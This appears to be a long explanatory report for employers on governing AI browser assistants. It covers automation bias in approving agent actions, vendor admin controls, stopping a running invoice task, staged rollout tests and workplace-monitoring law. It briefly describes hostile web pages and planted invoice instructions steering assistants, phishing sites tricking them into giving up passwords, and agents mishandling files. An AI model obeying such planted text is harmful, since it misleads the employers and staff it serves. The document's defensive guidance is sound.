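Psychologists studied this question in cockpits and control rooms long before AI assistants existed. Their term *automation bias* means the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence against it, and *habituation* means paying less attention to a signal as it recurs. Most of the newer evidence comes from programming, where people have been approving agents' actions the longest.

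In the largest test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

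A person and the checker together would have done hardly better than the checker alone. The checker missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those:

1,053 − 937 = 116 missed by the checker

116 − 6 = 110 missed by both

Anthropic published these figures to justify making Auto the default in its programming agent, Claude Code. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had little to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The figures describe shell commands and can't be applied to invoices, but the setting alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

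Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This is weak evidence that they approve without checking, because most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. They may read plans more carefully than permission requests, or the plans may be wrong more often.

Yan's experiment is closer to office work. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group decided on every action and approved 40% of the unrequested ones. A second group had a model that let some actions through and passed on the rest, and this group approved 46%. The third group wrote their own rules in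 advance and approved 67% of the unrequested actions that those rules sent back to them.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which most travellers would welcome. Without that action, the first group's rate is still about a third. People may have been more relaxed because no real money or messages were at stake. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which suggests that rules employees write themselves won't settle many decisions in advance.

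People's own accounts of how they review requests are more favourable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so employees might pay more attention if they were asked to approve only those actions.

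Mistakes in finished work are harder to notice than dangerous commands, because nothing about them looks alarming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants knew that the supplied checks covered only the basics, but they still missed 43 of the 71 faults that passed those checks. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An approver's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the work is right.

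A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the agent had plainly failed on the previous task. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. Eleven cases are too few to estimate the size of the drop precisely.

Attention also seems to decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their last tenth, while comments on the code fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the study had no direct measure of code quality to rule this out.

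Oversight can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people used websites with manipulative designs on their own and also oversaw OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, by watching recordings of it. The share who avoided a pre-ticked box that gave away their data rose from a third when they worked alone to 80% when they oversaw the agent. But when overseeing, they tended to follow the agent's path and overlook the rest of the page, and fewer of them avoided an unnecessary account registration than when working alone.

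More informative approval requests would remove one cause of bad approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had let everything through, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. If a request to release a payment says only "Allow this action?", the approver has nothing to check. It should show the supplier, the amount, the account number and whether that number has changed since the last payment.

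### What approval costs

Take an employer with 500 staff who each give an assistant ten tasks a day. A task may involve dozens of tool calls, but assume that they amount to 12 actions a person could sensibly approve, and that each approval takes 20 seconds:

500 × 10 × 12 = 60,000 actions a day

60,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 333 hours a day

5% of 60,000 = 3,000 actions, and 3,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 17 hours a day

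At 20 seconds per approval, approving every action takes each employee 40 minutes and 120 clicks a day, while approving 5% takes two minutes and six clicks. Yan's first group was faster, spending about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or roughly 8 seconds each, but even 20 seconds is probably too short for a real check. If each of the 3,000 actions in that 5% took two minutes, the total would be 100 hours a day, still less than a third of the time needed to approve everything at 20 seconds each.

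Whether the saving is safe depends on what the 5% contains. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, which makes 60 a day. If tired approvers stop 5% of them, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, then approving everything stops 3 and lets 57 through. Now suppose that the sorting sends 90% of the harmful actions to a person, and that approvers with fewer requests and better information stop 80% of those:

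60 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 43 stopped, 17 let through

The 80% rate is optimistic for permission requests. Yan's first group refused about 60% of the unrequested actions, and at that rate the same sorting would stop about 32. At the 17% rate of Anthropic's testers early in a session, it would stop about 9.

The 3,000 requests must therefore include nearly every action that the company could not undo or that would send information outside, move money or expose something sensitive. The other 57,000 actions will still include mistakes, but these must be ones that somebody will find and correct before they do damage.

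A limit of 3,000 requests across 5,000 tasks is tight. It allows an average of 0.6 per task, while the invoice task alone needs at least three, for the supplier email, the chat message and the payments. The 5% is realistic only if most tasks consist of reading and drafting. Putting 40 payments into one request reduces the number of requests, but someone still has to check 40 payees. If consequential actions turn out to make up 8% of the total, the employer should pay for the time to review 8%, or give the assistant fewer such tasks, rather than raise the threshold until only 5% need approval.

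### When the clerk is the wrong approver

The clerk is usually the right person to approve an email to a supplier, because the clerk knows what it should contain. The clerk's approval is not enough to release a payment, because it confirms that the clerk wants the payment, not that the company owes the money. A dishonest clerk would approve a false invoice, and an honest one who missed a changed account number on the invoice could easily miss it again in the approval request.

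Finance departments have long had one person prepare a payment and another release it. Introducing an assistant can unintentionally weaken that arrangement. If a clerk's assistant drafts the payment and the clerk releases it, two parties seem to have been involved, but both acted on the clerk's authority. If the manager's assistant approved what the clerk's assistant had drafted, that would be even worse, because no person would have looked at the payment.

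A second person should also approve deleting accounting records, granting access to a system, and writing to all suppliers at once, because the harm would fall largely on people other than the clerk. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who makes a similar distinction. He lets the automated check handle all of his own coding, but goes back to approving each item when Claude reviews other teams' work on his behalf.

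Requiring approval delays work. In a study by Yu and colleagues, reviewers took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in the first half of their reviews and 13.5 hours in the second, probably because the work was queueing. Payments may not follow the same pattern, but a wait that long would be awkward on the last afternoon before the books close, even though it wouldn't matter for an invoice due in 30 days. A manager could release payments in a batch at a fixed time each day, with a named deputy to cover absences. Holding every supplier email for a daily batch would do more harm than good, since most are harmless and some need an answer within the hour.

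A second approver can become careless too, as those code reviewers may have done. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and examining long runs of approvals without a rejection. An employer could also use Anthropic's method by occasionally adding a fake invoice with a wrong account number to the batch, then telling the approver whether they caught it. A safeguard would need to block payment of the fake invoice. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of the increase.

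When an assistant prepares a supplier payment in a clerk's browser, the manager should check the payment against the supplier's own statement, not the assistant's summary of it. The manager also has to approve the payment from a separate account, because the assistant can press any button in that browser that the clerk can.

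## What can an organisation permit, restrict or stop?

An approval rule protects a payment only if the assistant runs where the employer's rules apply. An employer therefore has to decide whether to allow assistants in the browser, and then choose settings that enforce that decision.

### Blocking or managing

In December 2025 Gartner advised employers to block AI browsers for now. Its definition covers any browser that has an AI sidebar and can carry out tasks on websites by itself. Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers 'now'* names Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas as examples.

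Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the reasons for the pause. Page content goes to the vendor's cloud, hostile pages can steer the assistant, and a phishing site can trick it into giving up a password. The assistant can also make expensive mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight, and employees might have it complete their compulsory security training. Gartner thought the default settings favoured convenience over security, and that cautious organisations might have to block AI browsers for longer. Information Security Buzz reports that Gartner recommended risk analysis, strict policies and continuous monitoring for organisations that went ahead anyway.

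Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* replied that the risks come from the AI and its link to the cloud, wherever the employee uses it. An employer can ban Comet, but similar assistants are built into Microsoft 365, Slack and Zoom, and an employee without an AI browser can paste the same document into a chatbot. The article promotes six security vendors, so its preference for monitoring over a ban is not impartial, but its point about the source of the risks has held up well. Atlas has closed and its agent has moved into a desktop app. Thurrott's *Gartner* pointed out at the time that Microsoft Edge already met the definition of an AI browser and that Chrome soon would. Few offices could now block every AI browser, but employers can turn off the feature that acts for the user. Gartner's reasons for a ban apply just as much to a desktop app, so they support wider restrictions.

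The critics' other claim is that bans push people towards unapproved tools. Whether that makes a ban counterproductive depends on two numbers. Suppose 200 of 500 employees would use an approved assistant, and 40 of them would carry on with personal accounts after a ban. The ban lowers the total risk only if each of those 40 adds less than five times the risk of an approved user:

200 ÷ 40 = 5

An employer can estimate the 40 from its network records. Nobody seems to have measured the multiple, and it could easily exceed five if the personal accounts have no site restrictions and the employer has no logs of them.

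There is little evidence on what employers did. AllMind, a news aggregator, reports that Cyberhaven found at least one Atlas user in 27.7% of organisations, a threshold that a large company can easily meet. In an undated survey of 400 IT and security staff in North America, which Google Cloud commissioned, 92% of organisations permitted public generative AI, but that includes chatbots that cannot act. Neither figure shows how many employers blocked AI browsers.

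Gartner does not appear to have revised its advice by December 2026. However, it forecasts that a quarter of organisations will add a browser designed for company control to their remote-access tools by 2028, up from about a tenth, according to Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* (2026).

### Unapproved use

In July 2026 OpenAI put its general work assistant, ChatGPT Work, and its programming agent, Codex, into one desktop app. An employee can sign in to it on a company laptop with a personal account, and the employer's ChatGPT settings don't apply to that account. Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work* (2026) therefore advises employers to deal with personal accounts first. It suggests checking device and network records for the app and for personal sign-ins, then requiring everyone to use the company's workspace.

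Vendors let organisations restrict which accounts or workspaces employees can use. Anthropic offers a device policy that limits sign-in on its desktop app to named organisations, though the app reads the policy only when it starts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists Workspace Blocking, a feature that restricts which ChatGPT workspaces people can use.

An employer can also protect its data in other services by stopping employees from connecting their work accounts to personal ChatGPT accounts. If the clerk tries to connect a work Gmail account, OpenAI can refuse because the email address belongs to the employer's domain. The employer has to verify the domain and ask OpenAI's support staff to turn the restriction on, as OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains. The restriction covers about 30 services.

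These measures work on company devices, company accounts or both. They do not stop an employee from photographing a ledger with a personal phone. Google says that transfers to unauthorised AI services fell by 50% at organisations using Chrome's data loss prevention rules (The Next Web, *Google wants Chrome to be your AI colleague*, 2026). Providing an approved assistant that does the job well is probably the best way to reduce the remaining transfers.

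### Where each control acts

**Feature switches** work in the vendor's service or in the browser. In Chrome, one policy controls the Gemini panel and another, `GeminiActOnWebSettings`, controls auto browse, so the organisation could let the clerk use Gemini to summarise a statement but not let Gemini click. ChatGPT separates work on the employee's computer from work in OpenAI's cloud, and an administrator can allow either one by role, according to OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*.

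**Site lists** take effect when the assistant tries to open or use a page. If the clerk types a blocked address into Claude's built-in browser, the page still loads with a warning banner, but Claude cannot use its tools there. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes rules that can also allow a site but block uploads to it or downloads from it.

OpenAI's rules identify a site by its *origin*, such as `https://ledger.example`, not by page. If the accounting system shows balances and bank details at the same origin, a site rule cannot allow one and block the other. The employer would have to separate them in the accounting system's own permissions.

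OpenAI applies policies from top to bottom, so their order matters too. A policy marked "Stops after match" makes the software skip every policy below it, including the workspace-wide baseline. An exception for the finance team could therefore accidentally remove a restriction meant for everyone. Administrators can preview the result for a particular employee, and should do so for the clerk before saving.

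**Extension and device policies** control which software can run on an employee's machine. An administrator can let five people install Claude's Chrome extension and block it for everyone else. In spring 2026 Google began testing ways to block Chrome extensions by category or by an outside firm's risk score. The category block doesn't apply to extensions the administrator has explicitly allowed.

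**Connector limits** apply to specific operations. For many ChatGPT connectors, an administrator can allow reading but not writing, and can decide what happens when OpenAI adds a new operation. The clerk's assistant could then search the mailbox for invoices but not send mail through that connector. It might still be able to open the mailbox in a browser and press Send, so the site list has to match the connector limits.

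The table compares the four products in 2026. The dates show when the vendor or the press described them.

| Product | Default state | Site control | Group control | Export of activity | Stopping a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome Enterprise, March to August | Gemini panel on for most US Workspace users with the Gemini app; auto browse was for consumers only in March | Chrome limits each task to relevant sites | By feature and user group | A usage report on 60 listed sites, without the assistant's steps | The employee stops it or takes over |
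| Edge for Business, May to December | Off; a limited preview that IT must ask to join, not available in the European Economic Area | Only sites that IT designates | A separate policy, plus a Copilot licence | Purview's log of the files and emails Copilot used | The employee pauses or stops it |
| Claude, autumn | Chrome extension and built-in browser on, unless an Enterprise owner had turned them off | One pair of allow and block lists for both | By role on Enterprise; the extension's switch covers everyone on Team | Transcripts on Enterprise; an event stream on Team and Enterprise | The employee stops the session |
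| ChatGPT, autumn | Connectors on for Business, mostly off for Enterprise | Allow and block rules by origin on Enterprise | By group or role on Enterprise | Enterprise compliance logs, kept for 30 days | The employee stops the task |

Edge gives administrators the clearest control over where the assistant may act. Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) describes a separate policy for agentic browsing, so an employer can allow page summaries without allowing agentic browsing. However, European employers cannot join the preview.

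In all four products, stopping a task is mainly up to the employee. Administrators can withdraw access, but the vendors do not promise in their guides to these settings that this will end a running task at once. An employer should test this by withdrawing a tester's access during a harmless task.

### Why defaults matter

OpenAI turned its Atlas browser on by default for all workspaces on Business, its plan for smaller firms, but left it off for Enterprise workspaces until an owner enabled it. The product was otherwise much the same, and OpenAI told both groups not to use it with confidential or production data. Large companies got the safer default, although they usually have security staff to read such warnings. A ten-person firm might not have known Atlas was available until an employee started using it.

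OpenAI's actions that let ChatGPT edit files through Google Drive are on by default in ChatGPT Business and off by default in ChatGPT Enterprise.

Anthropic changed the default setting for Claude's built-in browser during 2026. In the week it was introducing the browser, its guide for administrators described it as "off by default on Enterprise plans". A later version of the guide said that the browser turns on by default unless the organisation has turned it off. An owner who saw that the browser was off and left the setting alone may therefore have found it on later. Anthropic also enables cookie import by default, so an employee's first use of the browser can bring in sessions from Chrome.

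Vendors can change defaults, so administrators need to check the current settings as well as their own past decisions. Comparing the settings with a saved list each month would catch most changes. OpenAI's audit logs have recorded changes made through its Codex policy page since September, but a log of administrators' changes may not include a default that the vendor changed.

Turning something off also often leaves earlier access in place:

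- If an administrator disables cookie import, cookies that Claude's browser already has stay until the employee clears them or they expire. The new setting can take an hour to reach an app that is already running, according to Anthropic.
- ChatGPT's "Disable new actions" setting applies only to actions that OpenAI introduces later. Those already enabled keep working.
- OpenAI's restriction on company email domains blocks new connections but does not disconnect existing ones.
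- On a Mac, an administrator can stop employees from enabling ChatGPT's "locked computer use", but this does not end it for anyone who has already enabled it.

### What an inventory controls

Site lists and feature switches cover known products, but employees also build their own agents. The AI governance practitioners whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted a catalogue of these agents before anything else. Microsoft sells such a catalogue, Agent 365. Microsoft (2026) announced on 17 November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it since its launch in May.

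An administrator connects a platform such as Salesforce or Databricks once, and Agent 365 then lists that platform's agents in its registry. Each entry shows what the agent is, where it was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. For some platforms, the entry also shows what people asked the agent to do, what it did and whether it succeeded.

Registration alone does not limit an agent, but Agent 365 can also give each connected agent an identity in Microsoft Entra. An administrator can use that identity to set conditions for the agent's access, assess its risk and revoke its access without locking out the employee. Microsoft was extending these controls to agents from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others in preview, and expected to finish in December. Agent 365's abilities vary by platform.

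The limits are more obvious for the clerk's assistant. The Anthropic product on Microsoft's list is Claude Managed Agents, which is separate from the Chrome extension. Even if the employer registered the extension as an agent, revoking its Entra identity would not sign anyone out of a supplier's portal that uses its own password. Microsoft has also announced ways to discover and contain agents on employees' computers, which may eventually help. However, an agent on a personal account and a personal laptop would remain outside the registry.

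The figure of 50 million does not show how many agents are active or how many have an owner who still works at the company. An inventory becomes useful when somebody acts on it, for example if a manager confirms each entry every three months and the administrator suspends any agent that nobody claims.

### Stopping the invoice task halfway

Suppose that at 10:20 the finance manager notices an unfamiliar account number in a payment the assistant has drafted. The assistant is partway through the 40 invoices and has corrected 18 balances, drafted 12 payments, emailed three suppliers and posted one message in the team chat. The manager has already released one of the payments.

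If the released payment might be wrong, one person should phone the bank immediately while the clerk presses the stop button in the assistant's panel and notes the time. Closing the laptop may not stop the assistant. A task in ChatGPT's cloud browser can continue after the employee closes the computer, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, and so can Cowork sessions on Anthropic's servers. Nobody should delete the conversation, because that may also delete the evidence.

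The administrator then revokes the assistant's permission to use the mailbox and any other connected service. Harmonic Security's plan for suspected data theft through a connector also includes disabling that connector for the whole group and suspending the employee's access to ChatGPT Work. These steps stop the assistant from getting new access tokens, but a 90-minute token issued at 10:15 could still work until 11:45. If the accounting system uses similar tokens, the quickest remedy is to make the clerk's account there read-only, though this also stops the clerk from working.

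Browser sessions have to be ended separately. Signing out on the supplier's portal normally cancels that session on the supplier's server. Deleting the cookie from Chrome removes only one copy, and Claude's built-in browser may have another if the clerk imported it. ChatGPT's cloud browser has its own sessions, which can stay active until they expire or the clerk clears them. If the portal has a "sign out everywhere" button, that is the best choice.

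**Scheduled copies.** The clerk may have set the task to run every month, so the administrator has to look for scheduled tasks as well as running ones. In ChatGPT Enterprise, employees can share a scheduled task by link if the workspace allows it. A colleague who opens the link sees the task's title, instructions and schedule, and can set up a copy. The copy would run on the colleague's own connections, and it might be hard to trace to the clerk because the link does not include the clerk's name.

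Turning off sharing prevents new copies but does not remove existing ones. To find those, the administrator should search for distinctive words from the instructions and ask the finance team. Tasks that start when an event occurs, such as an invoice arriving, are off by default on Enterprise plans. If an administrator has enabled them, withdrawing that permission stops them from processing new events.

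Stopping the assistant does not undo the changes it has already made. The employer has to check every change it made during the task, because an assistant that misread one invoice, for example, may have misread others.

| What the assistant did | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| One payment, now released | Ask the bank to recall it, then ask the recipient to return it | The whole loss |
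| 11 other payment drafts | Delete them and prepare new ones from the suppliers' statements | Nothing, if nobody releases them first |
| 18 corrected balances | Check each one and post a correcting entry where it is wrong | Both entries, which an auditor will want to see |
| Three emails to suppliers | Phone the supplier, then send a correction | The original email and anything attached to it |
| One chat message | Delete it and post a correction | Whatever colleagues have already read |

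Someone in finance should correct the ledger by hand and reconnect the assistant only after they know why the account number appeared. Restoring the ledger from a 10:00 backup would be quicker, but it would erase what other people had entered since. Asking the same assistant to undo its work is risky because its conversation still contains the misleading invoice.

### A staged rollout

Anthropic suggests starting a pilot of its Chrome extension with a short list of trusted sites and a limited group of employees. On a Team plan, the switch for the extension covers the whole organisation, so the employer has to use its Chrome management tools to limit who can install it. Claude's built-in browser needs no extension and is on by default, so employees outside the pilot could still have a browser assistant unless the employer turns it off separately.

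For ChatGPT, OpenAI advises administrators to check access to local and cloud work for every role before they invite employees broadly.

The tests should check the records the assistant was supposed to change, rather than rely on its own report. *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that agents still fell short on such tasks despite claims that they could do them.

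The number of tests matters as well. If an assistant makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

An assistant that handles 40 invoices correctly could still have an error rate of about 7%. To show that the rate is probably below 1%, the employer needs about 300 correct invoices in a row. At 40 a month that would take more than seven months, so testing on old invoices with known answers makes sense. These should come from many suppliers, because 300 invoices with the same layout test little more than that layout. This calculation does not apply to prompt injection, because attackers choose their text to succeed.

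These stages would suit the invoice task, though each employer has to set its own thresholds:

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Result needed to move on | Result that bars the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test data | Process 300 old invoices in a copy of the ledger | No wrong entries, and every change appears in the logs | It follows an instruction planted in an invoice |
| 2. Five employees, one month | Read real invoices and statements, and draft entries and payments | Blocked sites stay blocked, and staff rarely have to correct drafts | It reaches a site or mailbox folder outside its limits |
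| 3. The same five, two months | Correct balances below a set amount | Monthly checks find no error that staff had missed, and a stop drill leaves no later changes | Staff cannot reverse a test change, or the assistant keeps working after the drill |
| 4. The finance team | Run the task on a schedule, with people still releasing payments | Someone owns each scheduled task, and a deputy can stop it | A copy runs that nobody can trace |

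In the stop drill, a tester starts a task in a copy of the ledger. A colleague who did not set up the task then has to halt it, revoke the assistant's access and find a second copy of the task that is scheduled to run later. The drill shows whether the company can stop the assistant without the clerk, who may be on holiday when something goes wrong.

If the assistant fails a test, the employer should move it back a stage until the cause has been found and fixed. The employer should also move it back when the model, the way it reaches software or a default setting changes, because the earlier results came from a different product. After every update, a test on a sample of 50 invoices, with a planted instruction and a stop drill, would take little time and might reveal a serious change, whereas repeating all 300 would be excessive.

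## How far may an employer watch employees through the assistant?

Tests of an assistant rely on its logs, which also contain information about the person using it. Suppose that on the morning of the disputed ledger change, the clerk also asked the assistant whether a new medication causes drowsiness, then drafted a complaint about the finance manager but never sent it, and asked for help wording a message to two colleagues about their pay. A full transcript contains all of this, and its timestamps show how quickly the clerk works. It also keeps drafts that people decided not to send, which are mostly absent from an email archive.

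Employers can already obtain such transcripts, for instance through Anthropic's Compliance API. Illingworth (2026) explains in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* that Microsoft copies Copilot prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's own mailbox, which compliance staff can search. By the end of September, Illingworth knew of no employer shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into a company AI tool, but this is weak reassurance because employers rarely publish their reasons for disciplining people.

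### The case for content and the case against it

Security teams want to record the content of sessions because without it they can't tell whether the clerk or malicious instructions in an invoice prompted the change. The content can also clear the clerk by showing that the request was only to reconcile the invoices. Nobody knows in advance which session will matter, which is a reason to keep them all.

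Employees can answer that records kept for security are rarely used only for security. In its 2026 statement *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren*, the Austrian trade union federation ÖGB objects to Smart reports, an Anthropic feature that analyses how a company's staff use Claude. The federation sees an obvious danger that employers will use such tools to monitor and rate staff, even if they insist they won't. It wants works councils, which employees elect to represent them, to be involved before a company buys the software.

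Full logging could also weaken security by pushing staff towards personal accounts, as a ban can. Illingworth, for example, puts nothing personal into an employer's Copilot.

The two cases conflict mainly over who can open the content and for what purpose. Every argument for access to content concerns an incident, and none requires a line manager to browse transcripts.

### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

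An employer in the EU will usually rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis for keeping these logs, since employees can rarely consent freely. It must then show that the logging is necessary. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, it may collect only the data that a specified purpose requires and keep it only as long as that purpose lasts. Under Articles 13 and 14, it must tell staff what it records and why, how long it keeps the data and who receives it.

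Article 35 requires a *data protection impact assessment* before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. In 2017 guidelines, the EU's regulators listed nine signs of high risk and said that processing with two of them usually needs an assessment. One of their examples is a company that systematically monitors its employees' workstations and internet use. It meets two criteria because the monitoring is systematic and employees count as vulnerable, given their employer's power over them. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the employer must consult the regulator before starting the processing.

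No court or regulator appears to have ruled on employers reading assistant transcripts, so the closest decisions concern other kinds of monitoring. In December 2024 the French regulator, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000, partly for software that took regular screenshots of employees' computers and counted gaps of three to 15 minutes without typing or mouse movement as inactivity. CNIL pointed out that people also work away from the keyboard and that screenshots can capture private messages. The company had not carried out an impact assessment, and several people shared the administrator account that gave access to the data.

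In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romanian courts had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read his messages to his fiancée and brother on a work account. The Romanian courts had not checked whether the employer had warned him that it might read the content, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The European court's rulings bind the UK as well as EU countries.

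A court may still admit evidence that an employer obtained by breaking these rules. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected an employer's evidence from a *keylogger*, a program that records every keystroke, because the employer had installed it without concrete suspicion. In 2023 the same court allowed footage from an openly signposted camera, even if the recording had broken data protection law. ntv's *Unzulässig überwacht* (2026) sums up the position with a German legal saying that roughly means "data protection does not protect wrongdoing". An employee therefore cannot count on a court to exclude a transcript that the employer opened unlawfully.

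The UK has kept the GDPR's main principles. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the Information Commissioner's Office tells employers to define their purpose, choose the least intrusive means and explain the monitoring to staff. The Office lists keystroke monitoring among the practices that need an impact assessment, and accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime.

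### What works councils can stop

In Germany, the works council has a say over any technical system intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act. Courts have long read "intended" as "suited", so the employer's motives do not matter. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a paper from the employers' association Südwesttextil, concludes that the rule covers any AI system that makes such monitoring even theoretically possible. *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, from the law firm CMS, gives the example of Copilot writing meeting minutes, which lets others trace who said what.

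The employer must reach an agreement with the works council before it puts such a system into live use, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). If they can't agree, a conciliation committee can decide the terms. A labour court can suspend a system that the employer introduced without agreement. The governing coalition wants to make it easier to introduce AI at work, so some of these rights may change.

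In 2024 the labour court in Hamburg found no such right where employees used ChatGPT in a browser through private accounts, because the employer could not see what they typed. A company workspace with a compliance export lets the employer see it. An employer that moves staff off personal accounts to gain control will therefore usually need the works council's agreement. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), from a research centre in Bochum, is a model works agreement with commentary.

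French courts have decided several disputes about assistants and other AI tools, but these concerned consultation with the works council rather than logs. The council gives an opinion but cannot veto the employer's decision.

| Court and date | Tool | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, 29 January 2026 | Two AI skills tools for all staff of CS Group France | The company had to suspend the rollout and consult |
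| Paris, 10 February 2026 | Copilot 365, in a voluntary four-month trial | No consultation needed |
| Paris Court of Appeal, 21 May 2026 | ChatGPT and an in-house editorial assistant at a media company | The company had to suspend the tools and consult |

In the Nanterre case, CS Group argued that its previous software already used AI. In its *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre accepted this but noted that only two business units had used the old tool and that managers had not used it in individual appraisals. The company planned to use data from the new tools for annual reviews and project assignments. The judge set a penalty of €500 for each day of delay.

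CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* explains that the Paris judge gave weight to the trial's short length and employees' ability to decline. Copilot was also not tied to particular tasks or jobs. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) reports that, in the media company's case, it made no difference that some journalists had already been using AI on their own initiative.

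The Copilot ruling is of limited use to employers because, according to CMS, the works council had relied on the rule about important changes to working conditions. A separate rule, which the Nanterre order quotes, requires an employer to consult before deciding to introduce any means of monitoring employees' activity. An employer that turned on full transcripts during a voluntary trial could still face a claim under that rule.

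### The United States

US federal law gives employers much more freedom. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids intercepting messages unless one party consents, with exceptions for providers of the communications service. An employer that announces its logging in a policy and has staff acknowledge it will often be within the law.

Federal law protects some subjects more than others. Under the National Labor Relations Act, most private-sector employees may organise and discuss their pay, whether or not they belong to a union, and employers may not spy on these activities. Searching transcripts for the clerk's message about pay could therefore be unlawful, even though the clerk wrote it on the company's system. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts employers' medical inquiries, so it could limit searches of transcripts for signs of illness.

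States add their own duties. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring. In California, employees of larger businesses can ask to see the data held about them and have it deleted. Since January 2026, regulations there have also required a risk assessment if software infers people's performance at work by systematically observing them. Since the same month, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline or dismissal.

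Meta's monitoring of its own staff shows how much location matters. In April 2026 it began installing software on US employees' computers that records mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots to train AI (Roytburg, 2026). US staff could not opt out, according to RTÉ, and TechSpot reports that the tool covered more than 200 apps and websites. *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) reports that Meta left out its staff in Europe, where privacy law does not permit this kind of surveillance. After US staff complained, Meta promised changes to the programme. IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme* describes these changes as giving staff more control.

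### When the EU AI Act applies

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, an employer may not use a tool that judges from the clerk's voice or face whether they are frustrated. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, so it would not normally apply to a guess based only on typed prompts. Since August 2026, vendors have had to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI.

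The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, but that date hardly affects office assistants.

A general assistant is not high-risk merely because employees use it. Its classification depends on its *intended purpose*, the use that the vendor specifies. Annex III covers systems intended for hiring, for decisions on promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating their performance. Reconciling invoices is not one of these uses, but ranking the clerks by their transcripts would be, if the finance manager had the assistant do that. Co-op Legal Services in the UK uses AI to score staff calls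 against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026). An EU employer that did the same would probably be using a high-risk system.

Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, such as technical documentation and risk management. An employer that ignores a vendor's warning not to evaluate individuals with its product could therefore become responsible for much of the vendor's compliance work.

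Before using a high-risk system, employers will have to inform workers' representatives and the affected employees. They will also have to arrange human oversight and keep the logs they control for at least six months. With ChatGPT, keeping the compliance logs that long would mean exporting them before they expire.

### Three designs for the invoice task

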